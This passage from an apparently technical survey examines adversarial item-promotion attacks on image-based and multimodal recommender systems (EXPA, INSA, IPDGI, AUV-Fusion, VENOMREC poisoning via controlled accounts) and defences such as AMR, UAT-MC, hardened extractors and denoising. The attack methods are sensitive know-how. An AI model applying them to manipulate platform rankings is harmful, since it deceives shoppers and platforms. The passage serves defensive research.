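Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, instead combine three encoders in a defence called ZePAD. Two are public encoders that the defender fine-tunes on attacked images. The third is a private encoder that the defender trains on clean local images. Each has its own classifier. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from classifier $i$, its share of the final decision is

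$$W_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}, \qquad c_i = m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

A classifier that is 90% confident gets about six times the weight of one that is 50% confident. The private encoder tends to be more confident than the two hardened encoders on clean images and less confident on attacked ones.

The table shows average accuracy over eleven encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The attack is AdvEncoder with 10 units per pixel, and the attacker knows one of the two public encoders.

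| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 69.72% | 93.18% | 14.89% | 73.37% |
| STL10 | 63.69% | 80.63% | 35.97% | 70.98% |
| Animals | 65.99% | 98.03% | 42.95% | 87.11% |
| Traffic signs | 70.10% | 94.33% | 14.22% | 70.09% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 50.51% | 72.90% | 23.52% | 62.15% |
| House numbers | 65.15% | 94.35% | 12.79% | 85.84% |

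ZePAD also did better than Gen-AF. With a SimCLR encoder on STL10, it reached 82.07% on clean images, compared with 68.69% for Gen-AF, and 73.26% under AdvEncoder, compared with 62.28%.

The large gains on clean images are hard to credit to the defence itself, because ZePAD adds an encoder trained on the task's own data and would probably beat a single frozen public encoder even without an attack. In a harder test, the attacker knew both public encoders, and the undefended system also used both. Clean accuracy then fell on three of the six tasks, by up to 1.94 percentage points, so "zero sacrifice" is a slight exaggeration. The protection was still strong. On CIFAR10, for example, accuracy under attack rose from 14.18% to 80.05%.

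An ablation on the animal task helps explain the protection. A single undefended encoder classified 35.46% of attacked images correctly. Combining three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 59.40%, and adding the fine-tuning raised it to 74.71%. About 60% of the improvement came from no longer depending on a single public encoder. A recommender could probably also benefit from using several encoders, but it would need a different way to combine them, since a ranking score is not a class probability.

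The defence has not been tested against the attacks that matter most for promotion. The tests used untargeted noise, generated on public encoders rather than on the hardened versions, with small perturbation limits. When Lei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 16 units, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 fell from 79.46% to 57.75% for the five encoders they tested. Cohen and colleagues allow 20 units, and Liu and Larson allow 32.

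### Hiding the hook in a generated picture

Attackers can also make the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses one to make hook attacks less visible. Its attack, IPDGI, requires the platform's extractor but nothing else from inside the system, so it belongs in the grey-box row with EXPA.

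IPDGI first groups the catalogue's images into clusters and takes the most popular item in the target's cluster as the hook. It then computes noise that moves the target's features towards the hook's, as EXPA does. It mixes this noise into the random noise that the diffusion model uses to corrupt the image, rather than adding it to the finished picture. The model then restores a natural-looking picture, guided to stay close to the original, and some of the adversarial noise remains.

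A hook from the same cluster is easier to reach because its features are already close, but it usually offers a smaller gain as well as a smaller risk. For example, a clothing seller who makes a jacket's features resemble those of the best-selling jacket at least avoids the worst mismatches with shoppers' tastes.

Chen and colleagues tested IPDGI on Amazon beauty and baby products with VBPR, DVBPR and AMR, a version of VBPR with adversarial training. They report that it promoted items better than Liu and Larson's feature-matching attack and left less visible distortion. The comparison covers how well the attacks use a known extractor, so it doesn't show what happens when the attacker has the wrong one.

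### Building the picture from other people's histories

AUV-Fusion, by Ling and colleagues, is an opaque black-box attack. In the main experiments, the attacker sees the purchase histories of 10% of users and the pictures of the items those users bought. The targets are the ten items with the fewest interactions.

The attack builds a vector for each observed user from two graphs, one linking users to their purchases and the other linking items with similar pictures. A small network condenses these vectors into a perturbation of 3,136 numbers. The attacker adds this perturbation to a diffusion model's compressed representation of the target's picture, and the model then produces the final image in 50 steps.

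The attacker still uses an unmodified public model, such as a ResNet, to extract the new picture's features. To train the small network, the attacker compares these features with the users' vectors and rewards a match. Two other terms in the training objective keep the picture close to the original in structure and in CLIP features. In a test with 100 volunteers, who saw each pair of pictures for five seconds, AUV-Fusion's images were harder to tell from the originals than those of rival attacks.

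These are the HR@5 values on Amazon men's clothing:

| Ranker | EXPA | INSA | AUV-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.0205 |
| DVBPR | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| AMR | 0.0018 | 0.0037 | 0.0095 |

Under VBPR, AUV-Fusion's hit rate is 17 times INSA's and almost 100 times EXPA's. The advantage is much smaller on Tradesy, where HR@20 under VBPR is 0.0137 for AUV-Fusion, 0.0122 for INSA and 0.0099 for EXPA. An attack that copies the visual style of popular items does as well as AUV-Fusion there.

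The Amazon comparison looks less impressive next to Liu and Larson's results on the same dataset, where INSA reached a hit rate of 0.2678 under VBPR, 13 times AUV-Fusion's, and EXPA reached 0.0150. Ling and colleagues ran every attack in a black-box setting, so their INSA presumably used a substitute for the real recommender and was no longer an insider attack. Their EXPA had a lower hit rate than Liu and Larson's unaltered photos (0.0017). The two papers used different target items, but a gap this large suggests that Ling and colleagues' baselines were weak.

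Two of Ling and colleagues' own tests also cast doubt on their explanation that the attack succeeds because it captures users' preferences. When they switched off the perturbation and the diffusion model only redrew the picture, HR@5 under VBPR still averaged 0.0082, well above every rival attack. When they trained the attack on Tradesy users and applied it to Amazon, it reached 0.0188, nearly as high as when they trained it on Amazon's own users. Information about the platform's customers therefore seems to add little. The tables do not include results for the unaltered photos of the ten target items, so some of the apparent gain may be due to the choice of items.

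It is also unclear how much the attacker's extractor differed from the platform's. Ling and colleagues give ResNet as an example of both, so the two may have matched under VBPR. DVBPR is a cleaner test because its image network is private. AUV-Fusion reached 0.0011 against DVBPR, almost the same as the 0.0010 that Liu and Larson measured for unaltered photos. This is weak evidence that the attack can promote items through an extractor the attacker does not have.

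### Recommenders built on multimodal language models

Some newer recommenders give a language model both the text and the pictures of the items in a user's history and have it generate the next recommendation. In VIP5, a typical design, a frozen encoder such as CLIP turns each picture into features. A small network, the projector, converts these features into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. The platform fine-tunes the projector and some small additions to the language model on its own data.

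Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *VENOMREC*, attack this kind of system by poisoning its training data. The attacker controls a limited share of user accounts and can edit their histories, reviews and uploaded images. They know which public models the platform builds on, such as CLIP for images and T5 for text, but not the parameters that the platform has trained. Formally, they want poisoned data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{mal}}$ that solves

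$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{mal}}}\ \mathcal{R}(\Theta^*) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(\Theta;\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{ben}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{mal}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the exposure rate, the share of ordinary users who see the promoted item in their top $k$, and $\Theta^*$ are the platform's parameters after training on honest and poisoned data together. The attacker cannot solve this directly because they have neither the honest data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ben}}$ nor the platform's parameters.

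VENOMREC replaces the problem with a simpler one that the attacker can work on at home. Public CLIP and T5 models act as a stand-in that turns an item's text and picture into a single vector $z$. The attacker collects the vectors of best-selling items in the target's category and averages them:

$$z^{\star} = \frac{\bar z}{\lVert \bar z\rVert_2}, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j$$

The attack then increases the cosine similarity between the target's vector and $z^\star$. If the $z_j$ all have length one, $z^\star$ points in the direction with the highest average similarity to the best-sellers. It is much like the estimated centre that could have replaced EXPA's single hook.

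Guan and colleagues argue that an attacker has to change both the picture and the text. If only the picture moves towards the best-sellers, the model still gets accurate information about the item from its description. For example, if a system simply averaged the image and text vectors, changing the image alone would move the combined vector only half as far as the image vector. Real systems combine the two in more complicated ways, but the same logic applies.

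To decide what to edit, VENOMREC uses the stand-in's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word and each image patch influence one another. It selects the most influential ones and alternates between image and text edits, recalculating the weights after each round. The image edit looks like a PGD step:

$$v_{r+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(v_r + \eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(d_r \odot m)\big)$$

Here $v_r$ contains the patch features after $r$ rounds, $\eta$ is the step size, and the mask $m$ restricts the change to the selected patches ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). The attack chooses the direction $d_r$ by trying a small set of candidate changes and keeping the one that brings $z$ closest to $z^\star$, without computing a gradient. This is surprising, since the attacker could backpropagate through the public models and would probably find a better direction.

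A bigger limitation is that the update changes features rather than pixels, so a fake reviewer would still have to find a photo that produces those features. Since the encoder is public, they could search for one with EXPA's method, but the photo's features would probably be only an approximate match.

### Why words need a different method

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, from 120 to 121, but can't move the word "cotton" slightly toward "linen". A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector for each. The attacker can compute the gradient with respect to these vectors, but adding $\varepsilon$ times its sign produces a vector that matches no token, so the attacker has no text to upload.

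The gradient can still suggest replacements. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors for tokens $a$ and $b$, swapping $a$ for $b$ changes the score by approximately

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_a}$$

The estimate is rough because the vectors of two tokens usually lie far apart, and a gradient is reliable only for small changes. The attacker therefore has to run the most promising replacements through the model to measure their actual effect. T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 12-token title has about 384,000 possible single replacements and 68 billion double ones, which is too many to test them all.

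Text also has no good equivalent of the pixel budget. An image attack can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, but a shopper can read every changed word. Replacing a word may make the description false or ungrammatical.

VENOMREC does not use the gradient for text either. At each selected position, it samples replacements and keeps the one that brings the item's vector closest to $z^\star$ while the sentence stays fluent. It rejects replacements that make the text fit the picture noticeably less well. This greedy search can miss words that help only in combination, but it produces real text that a reviewer could post.

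### How much exposure the poisoning buys

Across four datasets, VENOMREC put the promoted items into the top 20 for an average of 73% of ordinary users (a mean ER@20 of 0.73). Its average lead over the strongest competing attack was 0.52, so that attack averaged about 0.21. Guan and colleagues report that VENOMREC consistently beat attacks that changed only the text or only the images. The recommender's general quality stayed about the same, so a platform that monitors only overall accuracy might not notice the attack.

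These figures are for coordinated edits and do not measure the effect of changing the text alone. They are also hard to compare with the hit rates of evasion attacks, because VENOMREC's attacker influences training through many accounts, while EXPA's attacker uploads a single picture. Hit rates also depend on the number of competing items. A randomly ranked item would reach the top 20 for 20% of users in a list of 100, but for only 2% in Liu and Larson's list of 1,002.

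The result suggests that a public model can be a useful stand-in even when the attacker never computes a gradient. The attacker can use the public models to see where popular items lie and to check whether an edit moves the target closer to them. This only requires the public models to place items roughly where the platform's own models do. But VENOMREC's attacker knows which public models the platform uses, so the 73% figure applies to platforms that have revealed their choice or made it easy to guess.

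## Training recommenders and extractors on adversarial examples

With a linear head such as VBPR's, an altered picture raises user $u$'s score by $g_u(f(p')-f(p))$, which cannot exceed the product of two lengths:

$$s' - s \;\le\; \lVert g_u\rVert_2 \,\lVert f(p')-f(p)\rVert_2$$

A platform can try to train the head so that the score responds less to the features, or train the extractor so that the features respond less to the pixels. Researchers have tried both, mostly with adversarial training.

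### A min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\Theta$ that minimise a loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the data. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each input $x$:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \sum_{x}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta,\,x+\delta)$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand the attack. Solving the inner problem exactly is usually too hard, so training uses one or a few gradient steps to find a harmful perturbation. It then updates the parameters on the perturbed input and repeats with the next example.

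Adversarial training protects against perturbations like those used in training, so a small budget $\varepsilon$ leaves the model open to larger ones. A large budget can ruin the model's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues single out noise strength as hard to control in recommenders.

The designer also has to choose $x$, which could be the pixels, the feature vector or the model's own parameters. The earliest such method for recommenders, adversarial personalised ranking (2018), perturbed the learned user and item vectors and involved no images.

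### AMR: perturbing the image features

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018) applied adversarial training to image-based recommenders in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*. They noticed that faint pixel noise could reorder VBPR's recommendations and saw two possible causes. The noise might change the image features a lot, or it might change them only slightly while the score is too sensitive to small changes. Their method, adversarial multimedia recommendation (AMR), addresses only the second cause.

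They considered perturbing the pixels but gave two reasons against it. The platform would have to train the extractor together with the head, and a large network would easily overfit the sparse data on user choices. Every training step would also need a backward pass through the whole extractor. AMR therefore keeps the extractor fixed and adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to its output:

$$s'_{u,i} = \gamma_u^{\top}\big(\gamma_i + E\,(f(p_i)+\Delta_i)\big), \qquad \lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

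This is VBPR with one vector per user instead of two. For a user $u$, an item $i$ they chose and an item $j$ they did not, training minimises

$$-\ln\sigma(s_{u,i}-s_{u,j})\;-\;\lambda\,\ln\sigma(s'_{u,i}-s'_{u,j})$$

plus a penalty on large parameters. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the perturbed version counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training.

For a single training example, the worst perturbation has a simple form. The score is linear in the features with gradient $g_u=\gamma_u^{\top}E$, so the attacker moves the chosen item's features by $\varepsilon$ against $g_u$ and the other item's by $\varepsilon$ along it. The gap between the scores becomes

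$$s'_{u,i}-s'_{u,j} = s_{u,i}-s_{u,j}-2\varepsilon\lVert g_u\rVert_2$$

AMR thus trains the model to keep a safety margin, and a wider one for users whose scores respond strongly to images. Training can produce this margin by shrinking $g_u$, which hinders an attacker, or by widening the gap between the two scores. For established items, the collaborative term $\gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i$ can widen the gap without changing how the model treats images, but this does not help when the attacker's item is cold.

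Tang and colleagues start from a trained VBPR model, because adversarial training from scratch slows convergence. Each step computes the two perturbations and then updates the user vector, the item vectors and $E$. An epoch takes about three times as long as a VBPR epoch. In their experiments, random perturbations worked less well than the worst-case ones.

The accuracy test ranked an item each user had chosen against 999 others. With adversarial training, HR@10 rose from 0.1829 to 0.2033 on a Pinterest dataset and from 0.1747 to 0.1864 on Amazon women's clothing. For cold Pinterest images, it rose by 74%. Adversarial training of the head can therefore improve recommendations, probably because the perturbations keep the model from relying on accidental details of the features. These gains were measured on unaltered images, so they don't show whether the model resists attacks that promote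 an item.

### AMR under the insider and expert attacks

Liu and Larson ran that test by attacking a recommender trained with AMR. INSA uses the real head to raise the average user's score, and EXPA moves the features towards those of a best-selling hook item. The table compares HR@5 for AMR and ordinary VBPR, again with 32 units of noise per pixel. The last row gives HR@5 for the held-out item that the user actually chose, without an attack.

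| | Amazon VBPR | Amazon AMR | Tradesy VBPR | Tradesy AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest photo | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| INSA | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
| EXPA | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
| c-SEMA | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |
| Held-out item | 0.0191 | 0.0289 | 0.0241 | 0.0381 |

On Amazon, the insider moves an average cold item from the top five of about 45 of the 34,244 users to the top five of about 25,600. AMR offers no visible protection against EXPA either, since the hit rate rises slightly on Amazon and falls slightly on Tradesy. Only c-SEMA clearly does worse, and only on Amazon. This attack pastes the hook's photo into the picture without adding noise.

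The insider is about three times as successful against AMR as against plain VBPR, the undefended model. This may be because AMR makes better use of images, as its higher hit rates for held-out items suggest, and so gives a manipulated image more influence. It may also be because the attack on VBPR was poorly optimised, as its odd result on Tradesy might suggest. The published figures don't separate these explanations, so they aren't enough to conclude that AMR makes a recommender less safe.

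The version of AMR that Liu and Larson tested may also differ from the original. They describe it as perturbing the model's parameters, whereas Tang and colleagues perturb the image features. Liu and Larson also set $\lambda$ to 1 and reused VBPR's other settings, although Tang and colleagues warn that both $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ need careful tuning. A well-tuned original might do somewhat better, but the gap is very large.

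### How faint noise exceeds a feature budget

A budget on feature changes is not equivalent to the same budget on pixel changes. In the two-pixel example, the head is $g=(2,-1,1)$, and changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by 0.03. Suppose the platform has trained the head against feature changes of length 0.01. The worst such change raises the score by $0.01\times\lVert g\rVert_2\approx 0.024$. The pixel attack raises it more because it moves the features by $(0.01,\,0,\,0.01)$, which has length 0.014 and is therefore outside the set of perturbations used in training.

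The effect is much larger with real images because many tiny changes add up. If each of 150,528 pixel values changes by 8 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbation's L2 length is about 12 with values rescaled to 0–1. The extractor can then amplify the perturbation.

Anelli and colleagues applied PGD with 8 units per pixel to Amazon men's clothing and recorded the mean squared change in the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, which corresponds to a distance of about 16.6 in feature space. This exceeds the largest budget that Tang and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-50, considered when they initially searched for the best $\varepsilon$ among 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The comparison is only approximate because the two groups may have used different weights for the network. Liu and Larson allow larger pixel changes, of up to 32 units.

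Raising $\varepsilon$ to 20 or 50 is not an easy remedy, because a ball of that radius also contains a huge number of feature vectors that no picture can produce. The head would have to be robust to all of them, and it could do so only by becoming less sensitive to differences between unmodified pictures.

### UAT-MC: perturbing images and text together

Xian and colleagues extend this kind of training to recommenders that use both images and text, with a method called untargeted adversarial training with multimodal coordination (UAT-MC). In an evasion attack, the attacker picks the item after training, so the platform cannot know which one to protect. UAT-MC is "untargeted" because it treats every item as a possible target. For each training example, it perturbs the image and text features of both the chosen and the unchosen item to increase the ranking loss. AMR already does this with image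 features, and UAT-MC adds the multimodal coordination.

Xian and colleagues argue that image and text perturbations can work at cross purposes when an attacker wants to reach many users. Let $g_u^v$ and $g_u^t$ be the gradients of user $u$'s share of the promotion objective with respect to the image and text perturbations. The attacker adds them up over users:

$$G^v=\sum_u g_u^v, \qquad G^t=\sum_u g_u^t$$

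Users who respond strongly to pictures dominate $G^v$, and users who respond strongly to descriptions dominate $G^t$. The changed picture may then appeal to one group and the changed text to another, without pushing the item into enough lists in either. To check this, Xian and colleagues scored each user's contribution to a sum $G^m$, where $m$ is $v$ or $t$:

$$c_u^m=\cos(g_u^m,\,G^m)\cdot\frac{\lVert g_u^m\rVert}{\sum_{u'}\lVert g_{u'}^m\rVert}$$

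On average, between 26% and 58% of the users who were top contributors for images or text were top contributors for both, depending on the dataset and recommender.

Attacks optimised for one of the groups gained more than attacks optimised for all users. Xian and colleagues take this as further evidence of the mismatch, but part of the gain may come from targeting fewer people. Cohen and colleagues found the same with images alone, where steps that raised an item's score for one user lowered it for others.

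Computing a separate gradient for every user at each training step would be far too slow. UAT-MC instead rewards perturbations for which the image and text gradients point the same way. With $\Gamma_v$ and $\Gamma_t$ as the gradients of the perturbed ranking loss, and $+$ and $-$ marking the chosen and unchosen item, the alignment term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\cos(\Gamma_{v+},\Gamma_{t+})+\cos(\Gamma_{v-},\Gamma_{t-})$$

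Training starts from a normally trained recommender and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a user, an item they chose and an item they did not.
2. Compute the ranking loss on the perturbed features, $\mathcal{L}'$, and its gradients $\Gamma_v$ and $\Gamma_t$.
3. Differentiate $\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ with respect to the perturbations, and give each perturbation its full permitted length in the direction of the result.
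4. Update the recommender's parameters to reduce $\mathcal{L}+\lambda\mathcal{L}'$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean features, plus a penalty on large parameters.

The permitted length is 10% of the length of the feature vector in question.

The alignment term has no effect if the head is linear in both feature vectors and the training step uses a single user. In that case, perturbing the features rescales $\Gamma_v$ and $\Gamma_t$ without changing their directions, so their cosine is constant and its derivative is zero.

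### Results and accuracy cost

Xian and colleagues tested two recommenders on Amazon's baby, sports and clothing products. One is a version of VBPR with text features added. The other, MMGCN, learns from a separate user-item graph for each kind of content. The targets were 100 items with five interactions each, so they were unpopular but not cold-start items.

The table shows HR@50 in percent under the strongest attack, PGD with the alignment term. UAT is the same training without that term. The last two columns give Recall@10 on clean data, which measures ordinary recommendation quality.

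| Dataset | Recommender | No attack | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, UAT | Attacked, UAT-MC | Recall, undefended | Recall, UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | VBPR | 0.667 | 4.143 | 2.451 | 1.544 | 0.0503 | 0.0476 |
| Baby | MMGCN | 0.622 | 3.421 | 0.516 | 0.520 | 0.0413 | 0.0341 |
| Sports | VBPR | 0.025 | 7.279 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.0586 | 0.0508 |
| Sports | MMGCN | 0.024 | 0.581 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.0385 | 0.0317 |
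| Clothing | VBPR | 0.036 | 1.438 | 0.312 | 0.038 | 0.0384 | 0.0333 |
| Clothing | MMGCN | 0.014 | 9.134 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.0239 | 0.0221 |

UAT alone provides most of the protection, bringing the attacked hit rate close to its normal level in four of the six cases. The alignment term makes a clear difference only with VBPR on Baby and Clothing. On Baby, the attack more than doubles the item's normal hit rate even with UAT-MC.

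The Clothing result for VBPR is hard to attribute to alignment. Adding the alignment term to an attack on the undefended model raises the hit rate only from 1.419% to 1.438%, but adding it to the training cuts the attacked hit rate from 0.312% to 0.038%. A slightly stronger training attack seems unlikely to cause this roughly eightfold drop by itself. Xian and colleagues searched eleven values of $\alpha$ as well as ten of $\lambda$, and the extra tuning may explain part of the gain.

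The defence lowers Recall@10 by between 5% and 18%. Nearly all of this loss also occurs with UAT, so it comes from the adversarial training rather than the coordination. The loss would affect all of a platform's recommendations, whether or not anyone attacks.

Adversarial training also protects much less against attacks stronger than those used in training. Xian and colleagues attacked VBPR on Clothing with FGSM at 10% of the feature length, which raised the target's hit rate by 3,558% on the undefended model. Training with a budget of 2.5% reduced this increase to 2,487%, a budget of 5% to 522%, and a budget of 10%, equal to the attack's, to 27%. They did not test attacks above 10%.

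### An attacker who edits features and one who edits pictures

Xian and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every parameter and writes directly into the feature vectors. This is a worst case within the budget, because the attacker can make any change of less than 10% to the features that a seller could make with a real picture, and can also move the features in other directions.

A seller's picture may move the features by much more than the 10% budget, in which case the assumed attacker is weaker than the seller. Anelli and colleagues' figures imply that 8 units of noise move the features by 16.6, which would fit a 10% budget only if the feature vector were about 166 long. Each of the 2,048 features would then need a typical value of 3.7, which seems implausibly high for this network. Wang and colleagues, who retested AMR and UAT-MC in November 2026, also found that realistic edits far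 exceed the budgets that preserve recommendation quality.

The difference is larger for text, because a seller has to replace whole words and each replacement may change the features a lot. UAT-MC's results show that a head can learn to resist small feature changes, but the experiments did not test it against altered photos or rewritten titles.

### Hardening the extractor

Adversarial training of the extractor targets the other length in the bound, the distance that the features move. Anelli and colleagues tested it in 2020 with three versions of ResNet-50: one with ordinary ImageNet training, one with adversarial training using 4 units of noise per pixel, and one with free adversarial training. Free adversarial training computes the gradients for the parameters and the perturbation in a single backward pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and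 it runs 3 to 30 times faster than the standard method.

Anelli and colleagues combined each extractor with VBPR, AMR and a factorisation machine, a general-purpose model that can take image features as extra inputs. The attacker had full knowledge of every extractor, including the hardened ones. As in TAaMR, the attacker tried to change the category that the extractor assigned to an image. On Amazon men's clothing, the attack aimed to make the extractor classify sandals as running shoes. The recommender was then retrained on the altered images.

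Both kinds of training made the classifier harder to attack successfully. PGD with 8 units changed the label on all of the sandal pictures with the ordinary network, 24% with adversarial training and 21% with the free variant. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell less, from 89% to 48% with adversarial training and 42% with the free variant.

The table shows how the features and VBPR's recommendations changed on the same dataset. The feature changes are lengths calculated from the reported mean squares, and the counts are the average number of sandals in a user's top 20.

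| Attack | Ordinary: feature change | Ordinary: count | Adversarially trained: feature change | Adversarially trained: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.30 |
| FGSM, 4 units | 5.4 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| PGD, 4 units | 8.7 | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| PGD, 8 units | 16.6 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 6.5 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.67 |

Anelli and colleagues conclude that training the extractor on adversarial examples does not guarantee protection, because attacks still roughly double the count from 0.30. With free adversarial training, attacks also raised the count from 0.37 to between 0.56 and 0.64.

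In theory, a robust classifier should be an imperfect defence, because adversarial training teaches the network to keep its labels stable, and the labels depend on only part of the feature vector. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of 2,048 features. The features can therefore move along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any of these sums. Adversarial training does not directly discourage movement along those directions, but a recommender's $g_u$ may well point partly along them.

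The results fit this explanation poorly. With the hardened extractor, the count is about the same after every attack, although Carlini–Wagner moves the features nine times as far as FGSM. If the noise caused the rise, stronger noise should have caused a larger one.

The run without an attack is unusual in other ways too. VBPR's Recall@20 with the adversarially trained extractor was 0.0193 on clean pictures but 0.0129 after PGD and 0.0124 after Carlini–Wagner. Tiny changes to the features of one category should not reduce recall over the whole catalogue by a third. With AMR as the head, the clean run recommended only 224 different items across all users' top 20 lists, compared with more than 1,400 after the attacks. The clean runs with hardened extractors probably differed from the other runs in something besides the pictures.

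Comparing the attacked runs with each other avoids this problem. Under PGD with 8 units, VBPR's count is 1.57 with the ordinary extractor and 0.62 with the hardened one, about the same as with the ordinary extractor and no attack. For AMR, the corresponding counts are 2.13 and 0.43. By this comparison, the hardened extractor stopped most of the promotion, while AMR on the ordinary extractor stopped none. The results cover one dataset, and the tables include no repeated runs, but they suggest that the extractor is the more promising place to intervene.

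The most effective attack changed the factorisation machine's count by less than 9% on average, compared with 127% for VBPR. Anelli and colleagues attribute the small change to an implementation that makes little use of 2,048 continuous features. A recommender that ignores images is safe from manipulated ones, but it also can't use images to help recommend cold items.

All these attacks targeted labels. Anelli and colleagues did not test an insider who follows $g_u$ through the hardened network, or a seller who uses that network to run EXPA. Either might achieve larger score changes than the table shows.

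### Hardened versions of CLIP

Platforms such as Airbnb now use CLIP or SigLIP encoders, which have no fixed list of classes. That allows a training objective better suited to recommenders. Instead of keeping labels stable, a platform can train a new encoder $f'$ so that its features for a perturbed picture stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean one:

$$\min_{f'}\ \sum_p\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert f'(p+\delta)-f(p)\rVert_2^2$$

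This penalises movement in every direction of feature space, including directions that wouldn't affect a classifier's output. The new features also stay near the old ones, so the platform might be able to keep its existing heads.

Wang and colleagues cite Robust CLIP, a 2024 method for adversarial fine-tuning without labels, as a way to harden the encoder. But their main comparison uses ordinary frozen CLIP and SigLIP encoders and trains only the parts above them, so it doesn't show how a hardened CLIP would perform inside a recommender. The defensive fine-tuning methods Gen-AF and ZePAD were tested on classification, so those tests don't show how encoders hardened with them would perform in a recommender either.

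If a platform adopted a published robust encoder, attackers could also download it and compute its Jacobian exactly. The defence would then depend on how far attackers could still move the features with the pixel changes they are willing to make. Tests with changes of 4 or 8 units per pixel would not show how well the defence holds against a seller willing to use the 20 or 32 units that promotion attacks allow.

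## Cleaning images, detecting attacks and limiting uploads

Adversarial training requires a platform to retrain its head or its extractor. Xian and colleagues contrast this with data filtering, which changes the model's inputs and leaves the model as it is. A platform can clean every picture before extracting its features, or flag suspicious pictures. The platform can also make it harder for sellers to learn how a picture affects an item's rank.

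### Compressing every picture

Compression takes the least computation of any way to clean an image. Liu and Larson tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction on 100 cold items. JPEG represents each small block of a picture by its coarse and fine patterns and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value, so 3 bits per colour channel leave 8 levels instead of 256. They lowered the JPEG setting from 90% to 10% and the bit depth from 7 to 2 to find the mildest setting at which the attacked item's HR@5 fell to the average for unattacked cold items.

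They tested each attack on all 12 combinations of two datasets, three rankers and the two kinds of compression. Compression defeated the insider attack, INSA, in only one combination, but it defeated EXPA, which imitates a best-selling hook item, in eight. Two of those eight are weak evidence for compression, because EXPA under VBPR on Tradesy did worse than honest photos on these items even without compression.

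A platform would have to compress all its pictures because it does not know which ones are attacked. Liu and Larson warn that a picture compressed at 10%, or reduced to 2 or 3 bits, probably shows little or nothing of the item. They did not measure how much such compression would reduce recommendation accuracy. They also left out the semantic attack, which pastes the hook's photo into the picture, because compression strong enough to hide the hook would also hide the products.

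Rounding is a weak defence because it can leave the average change to the pixels intact. Suppose the remaining levels are $q$ units apart and pixel values are spread evenly between them. A change of $\delta<q$ moves a pixel to the next level, $q$ units away, with probability $\delta/q$, so the average change is still $\delta$. With 3 bits, $q$ is 32, and noise of 8 units moves a quarter of the pixels by 32 units each. If the score were linear in the pixels, the attack would keep its average effect. Rounding does erase faint noise on a plain white background, where every pixel is equally far from the next level.

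### Reconstructing the picture

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, place two trained networks in front of an unchanged VBPR model. One removes the noise and the other detects it. The method works as follows:

1. Make attacked copies of product photos with FGSM and PGD, changing each pixel by up to 16 units on the 0–255 scale.
2. Train a denoising network $T$ to turn both the clean and the attacked version into the clean photo. It has nine residual blocks, which learn corrections to their input, and a transformer block, which relates distant parts of the picture.
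3. Penalise differences from the clean photo in the pixels and in the features at three depths of a ResNet-50. The feature penalty matters because faint noise grows as it passes through the layers.
4. Train a detection network that turns each picture into a vector. Its training pulls the clean photo and the two reconstructions together and pushes the attacked photo away from all three.
5. In use, pass every upload through $T$ and give the recommender the result. If the upload and its reconstruction are more than 0.2 apart in the detector's vector space, flag the upload.

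The combined training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}+100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

where the last term is VBPR's own ranking loss. An optional extra step shrinks the reconstructed picture to a random size between 212 and 224 pixels and pads it back to 224.

Yin and colleagues first tested untargeted attacks, which are meant to scramble the rankings rather than promote one item. Here HR@10 is the share of users whose held-out item ranks in the top ten among 100 others, so higher is better and random ranking gives about 0.10. The table shows results for VBPR on Amazon men's clothing. AMR is VBPR with adversarial training on image features.

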